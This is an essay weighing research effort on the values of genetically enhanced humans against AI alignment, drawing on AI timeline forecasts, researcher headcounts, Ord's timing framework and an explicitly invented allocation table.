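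The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a wider range of people for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting events.

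In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that experts disagree so much about AI timelines that nobody should rely on a single date. In March 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which could take over the world if misaligned and would be doubling the rate of scientific progress. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
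| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 |
| Millidge | Large numbers of radically enhanced adults | About 2065–2075 |

These forecasts concern different events, but every AI date in the table is earlier than Millidge's. Human alignment could still matter, because a median date leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later. A smooth curve through Ord's three figures gives about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2070. If enhancement has an even chance of being common by then, there is about a 10% chance that radically enhanced people will be common before transformative AI arrives. On the AI Futures Project's view, that chance would be much smaller.

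### Who works on each problem now

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and related subjects. These figures include work other than alignment, and the total has probably risen since. If each person costs $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, 1,100 people cost $220 million a year, excluding computing. McAleese had earlier estimated that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest charitable funder of AI safety, spent about $46 million on it in 2023.

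Nobody has published a comparable count for human alignment. Philosophers have argued about moral enhancement for nearly two decades, and psychologists study gifted children, but hardly anyone works full-time on what enhanced people would value. An estimate of ten full-time-equivalent researchers is probably too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $2–4 million for human enhancement and empowerment is only 1–2% of the $220 million, and it is mainly meant to make people more capable.

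Perhaps 110 people work on AI safety for each person working on human alignment. A gap this large often means that the neglected problem has easy discoveries left, but it could also mean that other researchers are right to wait.

### When to do which kind of work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay by Ord, sets out a framework for deciding when to work on a risk. It starts from "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like. Someone who works on it early may choose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, do something that others would have done anyway, or struggle with a problem that later tools would make easy. An hour of work therefore tends to be more useful if it is done later.

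Ord then gives four reasons to work early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement or a technology is heading in the wrong direction, turning it sooner saves more wasted effort.
- **Self-improvement.** A skill or a well-run organisation is useful for longer if people acquire it sooner.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting others early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some work consists of stages that have to follow one another, as the storeys of a skyscraper do, and extra workers can't make up for a late start.

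Ord thinks research on specific problems done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growing the field or setting its direction could have ten times as much. What the first researchers work on may therefore matter more than whether there are five or fifty of them.

Ord was writing mainly about AI in 2014, when surveyed experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Most forecasts are now much shorter, so a long timeline is no longer a good reason to postpone AI research. But radically enhanced adults are further away than human-level AI seemed then, so Ord's framework now fits human alignment better than it fits AI.

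Much of the obvious research would suffer because it is hard to see this early what will be useful. A detailed plan for balancing kindness against intelligence in iterated embryo selection would be wasted if editing or brain implants overtook that method. Advice for the parents of children with IQs of 300 would be guesswork until such children exist. Psychologists and geneticists will also improve personality scores anyway, for their own reasons.

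Course setting is more promising. The companies that rank embryos are choosing which traits to report, and lawmakers are deciding what to allow. A norm against selling selection for intelligence without checking its effect on character would burden companies little now, while most have few customers. Funders could also set conditions. One person in an online discussion suggested that any charity offering free cognitive enhancement should require recipients to accept moral enhancement too, an idea close to Gordon and Ragonese's plan. No such charity exists, but it would be easier to write this condition into a new charity's rules than to add it later.

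Serial depth is the reason Ord is least sure about. Ord notes that delays in business seem to last a couple of years at most. Childhood takes much longer, and money can't shorten it. A study that begins with babies in 2027 will have its first adults in 2045, and waiting until 2045 to begin would push that back to 2063.

The first babies selected for intelligence have already been born, but studying them now would reveal very little, because one round of selection might shift a prosocial trait by only about 0.03 standard deviations. A study would need about 17,000 selected children, and as many others for comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, and there may be only a few hundred selected children so far. Asking their parents to join a register now would still be worthwhile, because researchers would struggle to trace the families twenty years later.

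Ord makes an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or which part of it matters. Comparing how siblings with higher and lower intelligence scores treat other people would qualify, since the result would help decide how much other work is worth doing.

### Is enhancement where AI was in 2005?

A critic of enhancement on LessWrong asks what, in hindsight, MIRI should have done about AI in 2005, and suggests doing the same about enhanced children now. Hardly anyone took superhuman AI seriously then, but those who did could influence how others came to think about it, years before large companies had invested in any particular approach.

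The human enhancement community is similarly small today. In June 2025, about 100 people attended a conference in Berkeley organised by the Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded. They included scientists, company founders and a fertility doctor. If some of them later run the industry, a few conversations about values now might achieve more than a large research programme in 2050.

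People who worry about germline editing also think timing matters. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, told Undark about the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to steer, but nobody knows enough to steer it well. By the time people understand it, it may be too established to change. Vijlbrief thinks there should be a point in between, and that for germline editing it may come soon. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, calls for a temporary moratorium because the science is moving quickly. Scientific American reports a concern that some people will take the apparent good health of He Jiankui's twins, and now Egli's results, as evidence that editing is safe.

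The comparison with AI in 2005 is imperfect because very few laws dealt with AI then, whereas dozens of countries already prohibit heritable editing and bioethicists have argued about it for half a century. Norms for embryo selection are much more open, at least in the United States, where companies advertise it to the public.

The history of AI since 2005 also gives reason for caution about early work. Much of the early technical work on AI assumed that designers would write down a system's goals explicitly. Language models instead picked up their goals from text and training, so a good deal of that work was hard to apply, as Ord's framework predicts. The early warnings attracted some people to the problem and others to building the technology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in advanced AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points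 out that MIRI and people close to it had a fair amount of influence over the people who now lead AI companies, yet failed by their own standards.

Human alignment could backfire in the same way. A researcher who tells the public that enhanced children could be made kind as well as brilliant also promotes enhancement. That is fine for someone like Benson-Tilsen, who wants more enhancement, but anyone who thinks it is dangerous should be more careful.

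Enhancement could also arrive sooner than Millidge expects. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that specialised AI might accelerate research on making people smarter. Suppose AI shortened the first stage of Millidge's timeline from 15–30 years to three. The first large generation could then be born in about 2030 and would be 20 in 2050, when the median expert expects AI to outperform strong professionals. People would have only three years to decide what to select for, which would make early work much more valuable.

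This could happen only if AI became good enough to transform biology and then took another twenty years to surpass the enhanced children. AI might develop this way if regulators allowed specialised systems and held back general ones. Without such rules, an AI that could do thirty years of biology in three would probably soon match the best human researchers in other fields. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Shulman expects large gains in adults to be difficult.

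### Leaving the problem to AI

Many people who accept that enhanced humans could be dangerous would still work on AI first. If AI alignment succeeds, a system far more capable than today's researchers could study how genes affect character, predict the side effects of each design and advise parents. One participant in the LessWrong discussion would also have aligned AI create the legal structure to make genetic editing safe. If AI alignment fails, the values of enhanced people will hardly matter, because misaligned AI may kill everyone or take control before any of them grow up.

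This argument is strong and covers most of the probability in the forecasts above, but it doesn't apply to every future. AI progress might stall for decades, or governments might halt it. AI could also become very useful without being able to resolve moral and political disagreements about children. Better predictions would help parents whether they wanted a compassionate child or an obedient one.

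Another participant argued that if AI is aligned, people's own misalignment will matter "much, much more", because AI that does what people want increases the power of whoever controls it. That seems right, but it is mainly a reason to worry about the people who will control AI in the 2030s, all of whom have already been born. Work on their values, or on the institutions that restrain them, would not need to address enhancement.

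The argument that misaligned AI would make human alignment moot also depends on how likely misalignment is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* values a reduction in the risk of AI takeover by multiplying the reduction by how good the future would be without a takeover. The same reasoning applies to enhanced people. If AI has a 10% chance of ruining the future, work on human alignment loses a tenth of its value, because one time in ten there will be no future for it to protect, and at 90% it loses nine-tenths.

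Forethought also warns that postponing work for longer timelines sometimes has drawbacks. For example, if nobody keeps a register of selected children, no later AI could recover the missing childhood records. But most genetic research on character could wait, and would probably be cheaper and better if it did.

### If AI development stopped for decades

The strongest case for starting soon comes from people who want AI development to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for enhanced researchers depends on such a halt. They see human enhancement as the most promising of several things to do after a shutdown and think it deserves much more investment than it gets.

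Their plan would reverse the usual order by enhancing people before building superintelligence. The enhanced people would help decide when the halt should end and what kind of superintelligence to build. Nobody could rely on aligned AI to sort out these people's values, because they would be the ones trying to align it.

On Millidge's schedule, the halt would have to last 40 to 50 years. A treaty with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 25% chance of lasting 45 years, and one with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 10% chance. No government has agreed to such a treaty. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, so agreements to restrain a dangerous technology can last that long, even if some countries break them.

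The plan could be slightly shorter if modest enhancement is enough. People selected as embryos today could be working by 2050, but they would score only a few IQ points higher than their siblings. They would not be the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and their values would need no special attention.

### An allocation example

The value of working on each problem now depends on four factors: the chance that the technology matters, how much is at stake if it does, how much of the danger research would remove, and how much of that research can't wait. The figures in the table are invented but not unreasonable, and they assume that nobody halts AI development.

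| Assumption | Human alignment | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology matters | 10% | 90% |
| Stakes: chance of catastrophe if it does | 5% | 10% |
| Share of the danger that each doubling of research removes | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that research that can't wait | 20% | 100% |
| Product | 0.01% | 0.9% |

For human alignment, the 10% is the chance that enhanced people matter before or without superhuman AI, from the calculation based on Ord's forecast. For AI, the 10% is the chance of catastrophe. It falls between the results of two surveys that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites, a median of 5% in one and an average of 18% in the other, though many people would now choose a higher figure. The stakes are lower for enhanced people because they would find it harder to take over than AI would. All the AI research counts as urgent because companies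 are training powerful systems now. Only a fifth of the work on human alignment counts as urgent, mostly course setting and research that shows whether the problem is real.

As with the earlier budget, people should divide their effort in proportion to the products. That gives one person on human alignment for every 90 on AI, or about 12 for the 1,100 who work on AI safety. This roughly matches the generous guess of how many people already work on human alignment. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

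| Change | People on AI for each person on human alignment | People on human alignment for every 1,100 on AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 12 |
| AI almost certainly comes first (2% instead of 10%, and 98% for AI) | 490 | 2 |
| A one in ten chance of a long AI pause | 52 | 21 |
| All the work on human alignment is urgent | 18 | 61 |
| Rule by enhanced people would be ten times as bad | 9 | 122 |
| The work is urgent and their rule would be ten times as bad | 1.8 | 611 |
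| A long AI pause is certain | 2.6 | 428 |

In the pause scenario, the example assumes a 70% chance that enhanced people matter first. It also assumes that only a fifth of AI alignment research would be urgent, since researchers would have decades to do the rest. The second assumption matters nearly as much as the first. A pause brings the two problems closer in priority both by making enhanced people more important and by making work on AI less urgent.

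Without a pause, no plausible change to a single factor makes the two projects comparable. If all the work on human alignment were urgent, the balance would still be 18 people on AI for each person on enhanced humans. Assuming instead that enhanced rulers would be exceptionally cruel lowers the ratio to nine to one. Similar effort is justified only if both assumptions hold, and each is hard to defend on current evidence.

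The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the assumption about doublings is least reliable when almost nobody works on a problem. The first few researchers might find that intelligence and kindness share almost no genes, in which case most of the others could work on something else. Or they might find a strong negative link between the two, which would justify a much larger programme.

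People who campaign for a long halt should already want more than a dozen researchers working on the values of enhanced humans. If they expect the halt to succeed, the example implies about two people on this work for every five on AI. A plan that relies on enhanced researchers to build a safe superintelligence should budget for this work from the start.
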